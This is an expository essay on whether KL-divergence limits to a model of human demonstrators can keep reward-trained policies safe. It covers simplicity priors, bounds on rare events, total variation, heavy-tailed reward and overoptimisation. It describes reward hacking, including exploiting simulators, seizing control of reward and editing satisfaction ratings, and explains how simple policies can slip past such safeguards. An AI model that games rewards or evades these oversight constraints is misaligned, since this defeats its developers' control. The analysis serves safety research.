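# Simplicity priors and the KL closeness of reward-maximising policies to models of human demonstrators

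## Demonstrators, predictive models and description length

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, the reward. Because the reward rarely matches exactly what the designers want, developers often keep the trained program close to a second program that predicts what trusted people would do in the same position. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this safeguard is weak. They argue that ways of acting that earn nearly the highest possible reward have short descriptions, and that a careful predictor that favours short descriptions cannot rule out such behaviour in a situation unlike any in its data. They conclude that the behaviour counts as close to the predictor even if no person would ever act that way.

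The argument has four premises, in the order that Cohen and colleagues give them:

1. In a novel situation, a Bayesian predictor of human behaviour has to give real probability to many actions that the humans would in fact never take, because it lacks the data to exclude them.
2. A program trained on reward can exploit or amplify that probability.
3. Policies that come close to the maximum reward have short descriptions.
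4. An open-minded Bayesian predictor should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour in novel situations.

Very high reward is a concern here because it is often a sign that something has gone wrong. Researchers who rewarded a simulated humanoid for walking got a bizarre gait, and programs trained in simulators have scored well by exploiting the simulator's errors. Cohen and colleagues cite both cases, along with theoretical work suggesting that more capable systems might score higher by seizing control of the reward than by doing the task. They conclude that a safeguard of this kind must at least stop the program from reaching near-maximal reward. They wrote that, as of October 2024, all leading language models were trained on reward and held close to a purely predictive model. The paper, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), later appeared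 in the proceedings of a conference on uncertainty in AI.

### Policies and the distance between them

A policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history of past actions and observations. The demonstrator, written τ, is the human policy whose actions supply the training data. The designers trust it only to avoid the particular bad outcomes they want to prevent. A predictive model, or imitator, is a program trained to predict the demonstrator's next action, and it only approximates the demonstrator. The base policy, β, is the policy the safeguard uses as its anchor, which in practice is usually the predictive model. For a language model, the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the base policy is the model after it has learned to predict text but before any training on reward.

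KL divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from β. For a single choice it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / β(a) ),

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits; one bit is 0.693 nats.

Take a program that handles complaints and has two actions, to write a reply or to pay a refund. The base policy replies with probability 0.99 and refunds with probability 0.01. After training on customer satisfaction, the new policy refunds half the time. Its divergence from the base policy is

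0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614 nats,

or 2.33 bits. A policy that always refunds sits at ln 100, which is 4.61 nats or 6.64 bits. Had the base policy given refunds no probability at all, either of these policies would be infinitely far away, and this is the feature that makes KL divergence attractive as a safeguard. The order of the two policies matters, since swapping them in the half-and-half case gives 0.64 nats instead of 1.61.

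Suppose that π is choosing the actions and that an onlooker who knows both policies is trying to work out whether π or β is choosing them. KL(π‖β) is the average amount of evidence for π that the onlooker gains. This evidence adds up over many choices, because the probability of a sequence is a product of step-by-step probabilities and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. A hundred refund decisions like the one above therefore add up to 161 nats. A KL budget is a cap on this total. Cohen and colleagues set theirs over the agent's whole lifetime and take the worst case over everything that the agent might observe.

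### A predictor built from many hypotheses

The predictive model in the argument is an idealised Bayesian one. It starts with a countable list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses. Each hypothesis ν is itself a complete policy and carries a prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to one. As the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule turns prior weights into posterior weights. After a history x,

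w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / Σ w(ν′) · ν′(x),

where ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the demonstrator's recorded actions, multiplied out step by step, and the sum runs over every hypothesis ν′ on the list. The predictor never settles on one hypothesis. Its forecast for the next action is the average of all their forecasts, each counted by its posterior weight:

ξ(a | x) = Σ w(ν | x) · ν(a | x).

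This average is the Bayes mixture, ξ.

Two hypotheses are enough to see it work. Say that a "strict" demonstrator refunds 1 percent of the time and a "generous" one 50 percent, and that the prior weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture gives the first refund a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. If the demonstrator does refund, the weight of the generous hypothesis jumps from 0.1 to 0.85, and the probability of a second refund rises to 0.425. The probability of both refunds together is 0.059 × 0.425, or 0.0251. The same number comes out of the prior weights directly, as 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.25. That is no accident: when one multiplies successive forecasts together, the denominators in Bayes' rule cancel, and what remains for a history of any length is

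ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x).

If the hypotheses are computer programs, some will run forever on some inputs without producing an action. Cohen and colleagues therefore use semi-distributions, whose probabilities for the next symbol sum to at most one. Any shortfall is the probability that no next symbol comes. Readers can safely treat these as ordinary probability distributions in what follows.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

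So far the hypotheses and their weights are free choices. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964), Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a computer can represent and giving more weight to those with shorter programs. The description length K of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. In *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2006) gives the example of a string of one million ones, which a few words describe completely. A typical string of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than the string itself.

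The simplicity prior gives a hypothesis with a program of L bits the weight 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the weight. These weights must sum to at most one to form a proper prior. Kraft's inequality guarantees this if the programming language allows no complete program to be the beginning of another, a condition that also lets the machine detect where a program ends. In the version that Cohen and colleagues use, the sum is exactly one.

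Solomonoff induction is a Bayes mixture over all programs with the simplicity prior. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present it as combining two old maxims. Epicurus said to keep every theory consistent with the observations, and the mixture gives each of them a positive weight. Occam's razor favours the simplest theory, and the mixture gives simpler theories larger weights. Marcus Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) extended the scheme from predicting to choosing actions, and the argument about KL limits uses that book's formal setting.

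No general algorithm computes K. One can find shorter and shorter programs for an object but cannot in general prove that the shortest has been found. The mixture used in Solomonoff induction cannot be computed exactly either, but Cohen and colleagues prove that computable estimates can approach its true value in the limit. They defend using it because it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. That is a reason to take the idealisation seriously, but it falls well short of showing that trained networks behave the same way.

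The choice of programming language deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. This constant hardly matters in the classical theory, which concerns learning in the long run, and Hutter calls a constant of 100 reasonable, "maybe even" 2 to the power 30. But a translator of 100 bits is about 69 nats, far more than a KL budget of ten or twenty nats. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) use a prior of the same kind over demonstrators in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, and they concede that there are no clear criteria for choosing the language. Any figure for the length of a policy's program, including the 20 bits in the example below, therefore depends on the language chosen.

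### The mixture inequality

Everything in the argument rests on one short derivation. The mixture's probability for a sequence x is a sum of terms w(ν) · ν(x), and none of the terms is negative. Drop all of them but one, and the sum can only shrink:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x).

Hutter calls this the most important property of the mixture. It holds for every sequence and every hypothesis on the list. Rearranged, it puts a ceiling on the ratio between the two probabilities,

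ν(x) / ξ(x) ≤ 1 / w(ν),

and so on the logarithm of the ratio. KL(ν‖ξ) is the average of that logarithm over sequences that ν generates, and an average cannot exceed a ceiling that every single case respects. Hence

KL(ν‖ξ) ≤ ln( 1 / w(ν) ) = K(ν) · ln 2 ≈ 0.693 · K(ν) nats,

with the simplicity prior supplying the middle step. If several programs compute the same policy their weights add up, which makes w(ν) larger and the true divergence bound smaller still. And since the ceiling applies to every sequence of actions and observations separately, it also covers the worst case over observations that the lifetime KL limit calls for.

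A hypothesis whose shortest program has 20 bits has a prior weight of 1 in 1,048,576, so its divergence from the mixture is at most 20 × 0.693 = 13.9 nats. This bound is the same over a hundred actions as over a billion. For comparison, making a one-in-a-million action certain once produces a divergence of 13.8 nats.

A fixed total can cover an unlimited run of actions because the mixture updates after each one. In the refund example, a policy that refunds half the time initially pays refunds more often than the mixture predicts. But each refund shifts weight towards the generous hypothesis, and after a few of them the mixture predicts refunds at about the policy's rate. However long the run, the odds in favour of the generous policy over the mixture can never exceed 10 to 1, the inverse of the policy's prior weight. For a 20-bit program, the limit is about a million to one. *Hierarchical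 Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a machine built to print zeros will beat Solomonoff's predictor on a sequence of only zeros, but that the predictor's excess loss stays below a limit set by the length of that machine's program.

The derivation is for an exact mixture, and a trained network is at best an approximate one. The usual training objective for language models, log loss, does have a Bayes mixture as its minimum when the training sequences come from many different sources. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, start from that fact and ask what happens to the guarantee when a network misses the minimum by a small amount, η bits over a whole sequence. In place of log₂(1/w) bits, their ceiling on the divergence is

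1.58 · ( log₂(1/w) + η/w ) bits.

For a 20-bit hypothesis and a shortfall of a thousandth of a bit, the upper bound rises from 20 bits to about 1,690. Li and Teng prove that extra prediction error of this order is unavoidable in the worst case, for infinitely many hypotheses. Averaged over hypotheses by their prior weight, the extra error is only of order η. A good approximation to the mixture may therefore inherit the inequality for most hypotheses, weighted by the prior, and still fail badly on a particular one. Because the penalty term doubles with every bit of program length, the guarantee holds up best for the shortest programs, which are the ones the argument needs.

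### The demonstrator and every other short program

The standard use of the inequality is to put the demonstrator in the place of ν. If some program on the list computes τ, then

KL(τ‖ξ) ≤ 0.693 · K(τ) nats.

Nobody knows the description length of a person's way of acting. If it is a million bits, the total divergence over the demonstrator's lifetime is at most about 693,000 nats, which over a billion actions averages less than 0.0007 nats per action. Hutter shows that the total divergence also bounds the sum of the expected squared differences between predicted and true probabilities. Because this sum stays finite however long the demonstrator acts, its terms shrink to zero, and the predictions converge to the demonstrator's actual probabilities.

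This result does not require situations to repeat, or the demonstrator to be consistent or deterministic. It explains why imitation by prediction succeeds on the histories that the demonstrator produces, which are the only ones that the average in KL(τ‖ξ) covers.

The ceiling applies to any ν on the list, whether or not ν is the demonstrator. Solomonoff's list contains every policy that a program can compute, including one that pays a refund to anyone who writes in and one that always picks the action first in alphabetical order. If a policy has a 20-bit program, it lies within 13.9 nats of the predictive model over its whole lifetime. The guarantee is far looser for the demonstrator, whose program is a million bits long. A policy can therefore be close to the predictive model without being close to the demonstrator. The same bound is the basis for premise 4, since a shorter program guarantees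 the policy's behaviour a higher minimum probability under the mixture.

It would be a mistake to stop here and declare the case proved. The 13.9 nats apply to a policy that acts from the very first step, before the mixture has seen any data. A predictive model in use has already absorbed a long record of the demonstrator's actions, and the reward-trained policy takes over where that record ends. What counts from then on is the posterior weight. The same derivation goes through with w(ν | x) in place of w(ν), and the ceiling on the remaining divergence becomes

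ln( 1 / w(ν | x) ) = ln( 1 / w(ν) ) + ln( ξ(x) / ν(x) ).

The last term grows as the policy's predictions of the record get worse. The policy that always refunds gives a written reply probability zero, so a single written reply in the record makes its posterior weight zero and the upper bound infinite.

A less rigid policy does only slightly better. Suppose the half-and-half refund policy has a 20-bit program, and the demonstrator refunded 10 of the 1,000 complaints on record. The half-and-half policy gives this record a probability of 2^−1000. A policy that refunds 1 percent of the time gives it about 2^−81, so even if that policy's program takes 30 bits, the mixture must give the record at least 2^−111. The posterior weight of the half-and-half policy is then at most 2^−909, which raises the ceiling on its KL divergence from 13.9 nats to 630 or more.

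A ceiling of 630 nats is too loose to prove that the policy is close to the predictive model, though the policy may still be close. Simplicity alone therefore does not keep a policy close to a well-trained predictor, because a simple policy that disagrees with the demonstrator will usually have disagreed somewhere in the data too, and each disagreement reduces its weight. The exception is a policy that matches the demonstrator throughout the data and differs only in new situations, since the data contain no evidence against it.

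## What a KL limit guarantees when the base policy is only a prediction

Whether it is dangerous for a simple policy to lie close to the predictive model depends on what a policy can do within a KL limit. Suppose the limit is b nats over a whole episode, and an event has probability p under the base policy β and q under the trained policy π. If p is zero, q must also be zero, because otherwise the divergence would be infinite. If p is small but positive, the limit still caps q.

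Sort all possible episodes into those in which the event happens and those in which it does not. Grouping outcomes can only lower a KL divergence, so

b ≥ q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

The right-hand side equals q · log(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. That entropy is at most log 2. Dropping the non-negative term and rearranging gives

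q ≤ (b + log 2) / log(1/p).

| Probability under β | Ceiling with 1 nat | Ceiling with 10 nats | Ceiling with 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 0.12 | 0.77 | none |
| 10^−20 | 0.037 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 10^−100 | 0.0074 | 0.046 | 0.090 |

Under a KL limit of 10 nats, a policy can produce an event in almost a quarter of its episodes even if the base policy would produce it only once in 10^20 episodes. The formula's ceiling of 0.232 is close to the true maximum of 0.229. The ceiling depends on p only through its logarithm, so halving the ceiling means squaring p, from 10^−20 to 10^−40.

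The smallest KL divergence that makes the event certain is exactly log(1/p) nats. The policy that achieves it is β conditioned on the event, which discards every episode without the event and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Each remaining episode becomes 1/p times as likely, so the log-ratio is log(1/p) in every one, and the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio, is also log(1/p). No smaller divergence is enough, because the inequality above with q = 1 requires b to be at least log(1/p). A limit of ten nats therefore allows a policy to make any event certain if its probability under β is at least 1 in 22,026, while the 10^−20 event requires 46 nats. Over a reply of 1,000 tokens, 46 nats is 0.046 nats per token, which looks harmless if one watches only the per-token figure. Producing the same event in one episode out of a hundred requires just 0.40 nats.

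The ceiling covers events in the outside world as well as the policy's own actions, because the environment responds in the same way to both policies and its probabilities cancel in the ratio. The converse applies only to the policy's own actions, since a policy cannot condition on chance events it doesn't control.

A KL limit works best against behaviour that stays improbable at every step. Taking a hundred consecutive actions that each have probability one half under β adds a total of 69 nats to the KL divergence. Behaviour that is improbable at one step but probable under β afterwards adds much less, because only the switch contributes to the divergence.

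### An imitator in place of the demonstrator

If the base policy β were the demonstrator τ, these guarantees would cover everything the demonstrator never does. In practice β is an imitator, and training reduces only one direction of the KL divergence between it and the demonstrator. Its average log loss on the demonstrator's actions equals the demonstrator's entropy plus KL(τ‖β), so better prediction means a smaller KL(τ‖β). Safety requires a small KL(π‖τ), in which τ is the second argument and π replaces β.

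π and τ can both be close to β in KL divergence without π being close to τ, because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distances, does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that, for any ε above zero, KL(π‖β) and KL(τ‖β) can both be at most ε while KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

The proof uses a single yes-or-no decision. Let the demonstrator τ always answer no, and let π and β be the same policy, which answers yes with probability p = min(ε, 1)/2. Then KL(π‖β) is zero, and KL(τ‖β) is −log(1 − p), which is at most ε. For ε = 0.02, it is 0.01005 nats. But π sometimes answers yes and τ never does, so KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

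This result alone does not show a serious danger, because the policy in the proof is the imitator itself, with no reward training, and the divergence can be infinite even if a forbidden action occurs only once in a billion decisions. The danger appears when we also consider how much divergence from the imitator is needed to make such an action certain. Suppose the imitator gives a forbidden action a probability of 1 in 22,026. Its divergence from the demonstrator on that decision, KL(τ‖β), is then 0.000045 nats, yet a policy allowed to diverge from the imitator by 10 nats can take the action every time. The demonstrator's data barely reveal the flaw, because an imitator that ruled the action out entirely would predict better by only 0.000045 nats per decision. It would take about 22,000 recorded decisions of that kind for the difference in log-likelihood to reach one nat.

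What would close the gap? The three policies satisfy an exact identity,

KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖β) + Σ π(x) · log( β(x)/τ(x) ),

where the sum runs over whole episodes x. If the imitator never makes any episode more than e^c times as likely as the demonstrator does, the last term is at most c, and a policy within b nats of the imitator is within b + c nats of the demonstrator. The condition has to hold for every episode that π might produce, including those the demonstrator never produces. A small average will not do. The pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose as a repair is designed to meet the condition with c = 0.

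### When imitation controls the reverse divergence

Two papers from 2026 prove that imitation can sometimes control KL(β‖τ), the reverse of the quantity that training minimises. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, needed such a bound for a method that learns a policy and a reward from the same demonstrations. Their imitator counts how often the expert took each action in each state and adds one imaginary observation of every action. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and N demonstrations, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the reverse divergence in a state that the expert visited n times at a given step is at most

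H · A · log( 4 · S · A · H · (N + 1)/δ ) / (n + A).

For 10 steps, 100 states, 2 actions, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.38 nats in a state that every demonstration passed through. In a state that no demonstration reached, the imitator picks actions uniformly at random, and the best bound in the proof is 20.8 nats.

Even that 20.8 depends on Xu and colleagues' assumption that the expert is "soft-optimal", meaning that the expert favours actions with higher value but gives every action some probability. This excludes an expert who never takes a particular action, which is the case that matters most for safety. To go from single states to whole episodes, they also need a constant that limits how much more often the imitator visits any state than the expert does. This constant is infinite if the imitator visits a state the expert never visits. The bound is therefore good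 in familiar states but weak in new ones, where the problem arises according to premise 1.

A reward-trained policy can also be much further from the demonstrator than from the imitator, even when those two are close. KL(β‖τ) averages over the imitator's actions, but the policy can concentrate on the rare ones. Suppose the imitator takes some action with probability 10^−4 and the demonstrator takes it with probability 10^−40. The two are close in both directions, since KL(τ‖β) is 0.0001 nats and KL(β‖τ) is 0.008 nats. But a policy that always takes the action is 9.2 nats from the imitator and 92 nats from the demonstrator.

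Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, come nearer to the condition that safety requires. They study a student that learns to copy a teacher, with KL(student‖teacher) as the measure of success, and ask how many episodes T it takes to pick a good student from a finite list of M candidates. Suppose that the teacher generates the episodes and reveals only the probability it gave to each action it took. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some learner achieves

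KL(student‖teacher) ≤ constant · c · ( L* + log(M/δ)/T ),

where L* is the divergence of the best candidate on the list. The assumption is that no candidate makes any episode more than e^c times as likely as the teacher does.

This is the same condition as in the identity above. Even before the student had learned anything, any candidate on such a list could serve as a base policy with a loss of at most c nats. The theorem does establish how much data is needed, but the guarantee that matters here comes from the assumption, and an imitator cannot satisfy it if it gives any probability to things the demonstrator never does. Liu and colleagues also examine a weaker assumption, which allows episodes with very large divergence as long as they contribute little to the average. Under that assumption, no learner given only teacher episodes and action probabilities can guarantee an error that shrinks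 to zero with more data, even if the teacher is on the list.

The guarantee holds again if the teacher reveals its whole distribution over actions at every state it visits. A language model can do this, but people cannot, since a record of human behaviour contains only the action taken and no probabilities for the others. It is not enough for the student to act and then ask the teacher how likely each chosen action was. Liu and colleagues prove that this can multiply the error by roughly the smallest of the number of available actions, the number of candidates and e^c, because the student may never choose, and so never ask about, the actions the teacher prefers.

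### Total variation distance

Cohen and colleagues conclude that, despite the weaknesses of KL divergence, another way to compare policies does much worse: total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. By their Theorem 2, the policy that earns the most reward within a total variation limit gives an action more probability than the base policy does only if the action is optimal for the reward. This holds even if the base policy is the demonstrator itself.

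The proof uses an exchange argument. Suppose a suboptimal action gained probability under the reward-maximising policy. We could then move a small amount of probability from episodes that begin with that action to an episode made up of optimal actions. Removing this probability reduces the distance by the amount moved, and adding it elsewhere increases the distance by at most the same amount. The new policy is therefore within the limit and earns more reward, which contradicts the claim that the first policy earned the most.

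The complaints program shows what goes wrong with a total variation limit. Suppose the demonstrator writes a reply 60 percent of the time, pays a refund 40 percent of the time and never edits the customer's satisfaction rating. The rewards are 0.5 for a reply, 0.9 for a refund and 1.0 for editing the rating to full marks. Under a total variation limit of 0.05, the best policy moves 5 percentage points from replies to editing ratings. Refunds become no more likely, although their reward is nearly as high and the demonstrator already pays them. Total variation counts each unit of probability moved equally, wherever it goes. Moving 5 points from replies to refunds gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, while moving any probability to editing the rating makes the divergence infinite.

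A total variation limit has one advantage that the theorem does not cover. It caps the probability of every event at p plus the limit, so a limit of 0.001 holds any forbidden act to about one episode in a thousand. A KL limit of 10 nats gives no such guarantee. However, small, legitimate changes soon exceed a tight total variation limit. If a policy refunds 2 percent of complaints instead of 1 percent, the total variation distance after 2,000 complaints is more than 0.9, close to its maximum of 1, while the KL divergence is 7.8 nats. A total variation limit loose enough to permit that change would exclude almost nothing.

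### Heavy-tailed reward

A KL limit can also fail for reasons unrelated to simplicity or imitation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and study the error's distribution under the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy earns an average reward above that level while its KL divergence from the base policy stays below that limit.

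The construction is a partial version of conditioning. It raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is now the amount of extra reward wanted, and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average reward rises by at least about c, since a fraction c/t of outcomes are now worth more than t. The KL divergence from the base policy is at most about (c/t) · log(1/tail), where "tail" is the base policy's probability of exceeding t. If the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, log(1/tail) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

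Suppose that under the base policy the reward exceeds t with probability t^−3, so its average is 1.5, and that a new policy raises this probability to c/t at a chosen threshold t, with c = 10. At a threshold of 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1 percent, which raises the average reward to 16.5 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. At a threshold of a million, the average is still 16.5, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail is exponential instead, e^−t, the same construction adds about 10 to the average, and the divergence is 9.9 nats at the first threshold and 10.0 at the second, so raising the threshold does not reduce it.

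Kwa and colleagues prove in general that when the tail is light, a bounded KL divergence means a bounded average, and the gain vanishes as the divergence goes to zero. If true utility is light-tailed but the error makes the measured reward heavy-tailed, that reward can go to infinity while true utility ends up no higher than under the base policy. They name this after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result carries over to language models because each token is appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text, so next-token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over texts.

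If utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy under a KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high true utility as the penalty weakens. This result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility follows a standard normal distribution and the error is zero unless utility lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. Selecting for very high measured reward then picks out cases with large errors in that range, and their expected utility tends to zero.

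They tested two open reward models, which are networks trained to score text as people would, to see which case applies in practice. One had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, had 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by a Llama chat model. The scores of the generated texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did the smaller model's scores of random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores of random tokens were light-tailed.

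A sample of 16,000 provides little information about outcomes rarer than 1 in 16,000, and conditioning on an outcome that rare takes only 9.7 nats. With any larger divergence, a policy can reach parts of the distribution that the sample did not. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of −1339.70 under the chat model. A policy that produces it 1 percent of the time has a divergence of 13.35 nats and gains, by their figure, 0.0257 in average reward. The printed formula subtracts a base reward of 0.3329, which would make the gain 0.0190; the stated 0.0257 follows only if the base reward is −0.3329. Either gain is tiny, and for the same 13.35 nats a policy could restrict itself to the best-scoring one in about 630,000 of the model's ordinary replies.

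The search did not cover every possible text, so it could have missed a heavy tail. Still, this evidence suggests that heavy tails are more a risk for future rewards than a problem in the two models tested. The failure also differs from the one that Cohen and colleagues fear. In the example with a threshold of a million, the policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy in 99,999 episodes out of 100,000. It is useless as an improvement, and whether it is dangerous depends on what it does in the remaining episode.

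### Overoptimisation and the current use of KL penalties

Experiments on reward models had already shown that measured and true reward can diverge. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies on a proxy reward and tracked a second reward that stood in for the true one. They measured how far optimisation had gone by the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. Cohen and colleagues describe the resulting curve as roughly quadratic with a negative leading coefficient, meaning that the true reward rises at first and later falls.

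The light-tailed theorem predicts no such fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are not independent, because text that exploits a reward model's mistakes also tends to be bad. They say the reward models in the 2023 experiments may instead have had heavy tails. Cohen and colleagues offer a third explanation, in which simple, unusual policies earn high proxy reward at moderate divergence. A curve that rises and then falls fits all three explanations, so it is weak evidence for any one of them.

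Instead of fixing a limit, developers often subtract λ times the KL divergence from the reward. This penalty discourages the policy from making rare events likely, but doesn't cap their probability. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for making the 10^−20 event certain is 4.6 units of reward, and a policy that can gain more than that from the event will still make it happen. Some developers adjust λ during training to hold the divergence near a target, which is closer to a fixed limit.

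It is unclear how much of this applies to current training. Cohen and colleagues' description of the leading language models is now two years old, and some published recipes for training reasoning models reportedly omit the KL penalty. A model trained without the penalty has no KL limit, so the argument against such limits doesn't apply to it, and it also lacks the protection of the ceiling on rare events.

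A KL term in a training recipe may also serve another purpose. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues penalises each update for moving away from the previous policy, which keeps single steps small but doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its starting point over many steps. Liu and colleagues describe the growing use of distillation in which a language model writes text and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for it. That method minimises KL(student‖teacher), which is the direction needed for safety, but it limits departures from the teacher, which is usually another model that only approximates people.

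### What each proof assumes

The proofs hold under different conditions, so a fix for one may not fix another. The last row of the table refers to the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which is about simple policies in novel situations.

| Result | Assumption about the reward | Assumption about the base policy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No triangle inequality | None | Close to the demonstrator, but gives some probability to an act the demonstrator never performs | A policy can be close to the base policy and infinitely far from the demonstrator |
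| Total variation limit | Bounded | Any, including the demonstrator | Only reward-optimal actions gain probability |
| Heavy-tailed reward | Unbounded, with a heavy tail under the base policy | Any, including the demonstrator | Arbitrarily high reward at vanishing KL divergence |
| Light-tailed reward | Light-tailed error, independent of an unbounded, light-tailed utility | Any | True utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens |
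| Simple policies in novel situations | Bounded, with a short program | A Bayes mixture with a simplicity prior | Near-optimal reward at a modest KL divergence |

The heavy-tailed proof does not apply if the reward is capped, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail. But capping can cause other harm. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to limit the size of a huge loss. A cap also does not affect the argument of Cohen and colleagues, because their utility function already lies between 0 and 1. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would leave the heavy-tailed proof intact but undermine the argument of Cohen and colleagues, which depends on the imitator's error. Their theorem also requires premise 3, which the heavy-tailed proof does not need.

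## Why a policy that nearly maximises reward has a short program

A policy that earns almost the highest possible reward in a complicated world will probably do complicated things, but it can still have a short description. Description length measures the program, and a short program can produce complicated actions by searching for them. Cohen and colleagues support premise 3 by describing such a program, which shows that at least one near-optimal policy has a short description. Others do not, since anyone can add thousands of arbitrary quirks to a policy while losing little reward. The argument needs only one, because a KL limit that allows a single near-optimal policy no longer keeps reward away from its maximum.

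A policy could also maximise reward without searching, by looking up the best action in a table of all possible histories. With two possible observations per step, a table for 50 steps has 2^50 − 1 entries, or about 10^15. The table earns exactly the maximum reward, but it is a far longer program than the short search program, which earns slightly less.

### The search program

The reward is a utility function U that assigns each complete m-step history a number between 0 and 1. A policy's value is its expected utility from the current history onwards, with the policy choosing the actions and the Bayes mixture ξ predicting the observations. ξ therefore predicts both the demonstrator's actions, which affect only the KL divergence, and the world's responses, which affect only the value. Cohen and colleagues give ξ separate posterior weights for these two tasks, starting from the same simplicity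 prior.

"Near-optimal" thus means near-optimal in ξ's model of the environment, which may be wrong. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward under a mixture of this kind. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions but not, in general, the results of actions it never takes. Likewise, a mixture trained on a demonstrator's record is least reliable at predicting the results of actions that no demonstrator took. A policy that is near-optimal in ξ could therefore earn much less reward in reality than ξ predicts, but it would still act in ways that no demonstrator would.

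Given U, a target and the current history, the program works as follows:

1. It plans with a small allowance of computing time, then with larger and larger ones. Each allowance c yields a candidate policy π_c, and the value of π_c approaches the maximum as c grows.
2. For every candidate so far, it keeps raising a lower bound on the candidate's value.
3. When one of these bounds exceeds the target, it stops searching and follows that candidate until step m.

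The program has to alternate between candidates. If it tested them one at a time, it would never move past a candidate whose value didn't exceed the target, because a lower bound can show that a value is high enough but not that it is too low. At each later step, the program repeats the search from the same starting history, finds the same candidate and takes that candidate's next action.

### Approximating value from below

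The search depends on lower bounds that rise towards the true value. These bounds come from treating the policy and the environment together as one program that reads coin flips and prints a history. A run that reads n flips before it prints a complete history has probability 2^−n. The value is the sum, over all such runs, of 2^−n times the utility of the history.

An algorithm can compute this sum piece by piece. It advances all runs in parallel, one step at a time, and splits a run in two whenever the program reads another flip. Suppose the run that starts with heads finishes after one flip with utility 0.6, which adds 0.3 to the sum. The run tails-heads finishes with utility 0.8 and adds 0.2, and tails-tails-heads finishes with utility 0.4 and adds 0.05. The value is then at least 0.55 and at most 0.675, since the remaining runs have a total probability of 1/8 and no utility exceeds 1.

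The lower bound converges to the true value as more runs finish. The upper bound may never come down, because the remaining runs may go on forever without printing anything, and no general method can detect this. The lower bound requires U to be non-negative, because otherwise a run that finished late might reduce the sum, and no intermediate total would be a guaranteed minimum.

To predict the next observation, ξ divides the probability of the history with that observation by the probability of the history without it. The one obstacle is that, although an algorithm can approximate both probabilities from below, the ratio of its estimates can rise or fall as they improve. For example, if the estimates are 0.02 and 0.04, the ratio is 0.5, but if the second estimate rises to 0.05, the ratio falls to 0.4.

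Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the division. This multiplies every policy's value by the same constant, ξ(history), which is the probability that ξ gives to the observations recorded so far. The ranking of the policies does not change, and the scaled value is again a sum of non-negative terms, so the algorithm can approximate it from below. To find a policy with a value above v, the program has to compare its bounds with v · ξ(history). It cannot compute ξ(history) exactly, so that product must be written into the program as a number. The history itself adds nothing to the program's length, because every policy receives it as input.

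### Why the policy is only nearly optimal

If the highest attainable value is 0.8, ignoring the scaling, the search's best lower bounds might be 0.5, 0.65, 0.725 and so on, with the gap to 0.8 halving each time. The sixth bound exceeds a target of 0.79, and the thirteenth exceeds a target of 0.7999. No bound in this sequence reaches 0.8, so with a target of 0.8 the program would search forever and never act, even if it were allowed to stop when a bound equalled the target.

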